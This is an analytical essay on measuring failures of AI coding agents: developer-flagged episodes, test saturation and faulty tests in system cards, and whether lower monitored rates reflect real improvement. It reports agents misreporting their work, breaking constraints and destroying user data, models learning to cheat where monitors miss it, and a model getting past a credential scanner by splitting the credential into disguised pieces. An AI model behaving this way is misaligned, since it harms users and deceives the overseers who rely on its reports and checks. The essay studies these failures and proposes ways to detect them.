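A failure counted only when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 read whole sessions and flagged 29,896 such episodes, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

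This method measures the failures that developers notice and complain about. It misses a special-cased function that nobody has run on other data, or a false claim that the user believes, so an agent that became better at hiding its mistakes would appear to improve.

The most common problem was agents breaking constraints, which happened in 38% of episodes. In 23%, the agent reported its own work inaccurately. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was lost effort and trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, a developer said the agent's changes to a cloud login service had destroyed user data, and that its next changes would have deleted the user accounts again.

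From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of failures per user turn fell, but broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of failures. A type of failure can grow as a share while becoming rarer. For example, if there are 100 failures per 1,000 turns and 20 are inaccurate self-reports, their share is 20%. If failures later drop to 50 per 1,000 turns and 15 are inaccurate self-reports, their share rises to 30% even though there are fewer of them.

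Multiplying each share by the overall rate gives approximate rates for the two settings. An episode can have more than one label.

| Type of failure | Share in editors | Share on the command line | Per 1,000 turns in editors | Per 1,000 turns on the command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 100% | 100% | 132 | 51 |
| Broken constraints | 32% | 49% | 43 | 25 |
| Inaccurate self-reports | 20% | 27% | 27 | 14 |
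| Faulty code | 23% | 8% | 30 | 4 |

Broken constraints make up a much larger share of failures on the command line than in editors, but they occur less often per turn. Their share is larger mainly because faulty code and other failures are much rarer on the command line.

The paper charts the monthly share of each type of failure but gives only an average slope for the overall rate, not the monthly rates that the same calculation would need. The slope does allow a rough bound. The overall rate fell by 0.000264 failures per turn each day, or about 0.12 over the whole period. If the final rate was still 0.132, the average for editors, it must have started at about 0.25, and the share of inaccurate self-reports would have had to nearly double for their rate to stay the same. If the final rate was lower, that share would have had to grow even more.

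Such a large increase seems unlikely. The share of inaccurate self-reports rose in both settings, but neither rise was statistically significant. Much of the overall rise may therefore come from the growing use of command-line agents, where these reports make up a larger share. The rate of inaccurate self-reports per turn probably fell. The evidence for a rise in the share of broken constraints is stronger, because that rise was significant in both settings.

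The move to the command line also exaggerates the overall improvement, because failures per turn are lower there. If everyone had switched from editors to the command line, with no change in the failure rate in either setting, the overall rate would have dropped by 0.081, about two thirds of the measured fall. The real shift was smaller, so something else must have improved too, perhaps the agents or the developers' skill in using them. Tang and colleagues have published their labels and session data, so others could calculate monthly rates for each setting.

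### Why developers' own series break

A developer can avoid some of these problems by giving successive models the same test, but such a series of comparisons rarely lasts long. The GPT-5.4 card has examples of three ways it can break.

When nearly every model gets close to full marks on a test, the test is saturated, and its scores no longer separate good models from better ones. OpenAI had already added harder tests of disallowed content for this reason. For GPT-5.4, it also replaced its test for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, with one that uses longer conversations in which the attacker adapts. It published scores on the new test for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but not for GPT-5, so readers can't use these scores to compare GPT-5.4's resistance to jailbreaks with GPT-5's.

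Other tests turn out to be faulty. In OpenAI's tests of chain-of-thought monitoring, GPT-5.4 did substantially worse than GPT-5 on two groups of tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory. In many of the Memory cases that OpenAI reviewed, the model's reasoning referred to a planted hint and seemed to use it. The monitor flagged this, but a separate grader found no effect on the final answer and marked the monitor wrong. OpenAI concluded that much of the apparent decline came from flaws in the tests, and decided to leave both groups out of future system cards until it repaired them.

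That may well be right, and OpenAI explained its decision openly. But a company has more reason to look for faults in a test that makes its new model look worse than in one that makes it look better. Leaving out the two worst results will also raise the average in later cards. A fair comparison would recalculate the averages for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 without those tests.

OpenAI can also update older models after launch, and it takes its comparison figures from their latest versions. Suppose a model fails 2.0% of the time at launch and 1.5% after an update, and its successor fails 1.4% of the time. The successor's system card would show a reduction of about 7%, although the failure rate has fallen 30% since the older model's launch.

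When a test changes, the best way to keep scores comparable is to run the new test on the old models. OpenAI did this in the same card with a revised test of whether an agent asks for confirmation before risky steps on a computer. If the oldest model is no longer available, a model scored on both tests can link them. In an invented example, release A fails 20% of the old test, B fails 10% of the old test and 40% of the new one, and C fails 30% of the new one. B fails half as often as A on the old test, and C fails three quarters as often as B on the new one, so C's failure rate is about 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of A's. This works only if both tests measure the same tendency, and errors in B's scores enter the calculation twice, once from each test.

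### What a lower measured rate proves

Even a comparison that passes every technical check counts only the failures somebody can detect:

measured rate = true rate × share of failures detected

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of a model's cheating and reports a rate of 10%. The true rate is then 12.5%. After further training, the monitor reports 2%. If it still catches 80%, the true rate has fallen to 2.5%. But if the model has learned to cheat less visibly and the monitor now catches only 16%, the true rate is still 12.5%.

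In its June 2025 post on reward hacking, METR warned that a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR concluded that if blatant cheating disappeared, testers would have to look more carefully than before. It preferred to use the monitor to find loopholes and then close them, since this doesn't reward a model for hiding its cheating.

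METR's best evidence that a fix can hide cheating comes from Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model's reasoning and found that the model kept cheating without mentioning it. Its own runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) offer indirect support, because each of METR's two methods for finding cheating missed cases that the other caught. METR also expects human reviewers to struggle as models improve. Almost anyone can confirm cheating that a model's output describes openly, but otherwise the reviewer may have to know the task well and read the code closely. None of this shows that a particular developer's fix hid cheating, and METR itself wanted more experiments.

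OpenAI gave evidence on the other side in July 2026, when it wrote about the persistent model whose internal use it had paused. The company built new tests from incidents it had seen and found that doing better on them "led to safer behavior once deployed in production". If that is correct, a lower failure rate on a well-chosen test does predict better behavior in real work.

The claim is plausible, because a test built from a real incident is more likely to resemble real work than an invented one. But OpenAI published no rates from before or after the change, and didn't define "safer". It also retrained the model, added a monitor and gave users more control over sessions, so we can't attribute an improvement in use to any one of these. There were no serious incidents after the model's return, but that period was only several weeks of limited access.

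OpenAI's other evidence came from replaying earlier situations. This mostly tested whether the monitor could catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI cautioned that the model didn't always repeat what it had originally done wrong. One of the misses that OpenAI rated as minor was a command that would have tried to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it could run, but the rating would have been higher if it had been based on what the model attempted instead of what happened.

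One of the original incidents also supports METR's worry. When a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, the model got past it by splitting the credential into disguised pieces and reassembling them later. The model openly described this in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so a monitor that read them could have caught it. But the model had still found a way around an automatic check, and OpenAI doesn't mention any training to do so.

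METR and OpenAI are partly discussing different kinds of training. METR objects to penalising whatever a monitor can detect. OpenAI described training the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, which addresses a cause of the failure and doesn't obviously reward the model for hiding anything. Both could be right, in which case how far to trust a lower failure rate depends on the kind of training that produced it. Developers often don't describe their training in enough detail for outsiders to tell which kind they used.

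Tasks that no honest program can pass could help show whether a fix reduced cheating. A pass on such a task proves that the model cheated, whatever it wrote in its reasoning. If passes fall after the fix by about the same proportion as a monitor's warnings, the improvement is probably real. If only the warnings fall, the model has become better at hiding its cheating. These tasks reveal only successful cheating, so testers would also have to read some of the failed attempts.

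In real use, reviewers could read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor had cleared. If they found no failures in 300 sessions, they could be 95% confident that the rate of failures they could recognise was below about 1% among cleared sessions. A developer could test OpenAI's claim more directly by training two copies of a model, one with the fix and one without, and assigning users to them at random. Reviewers who didn't know which copy had produced each session could then count the failures in each group.
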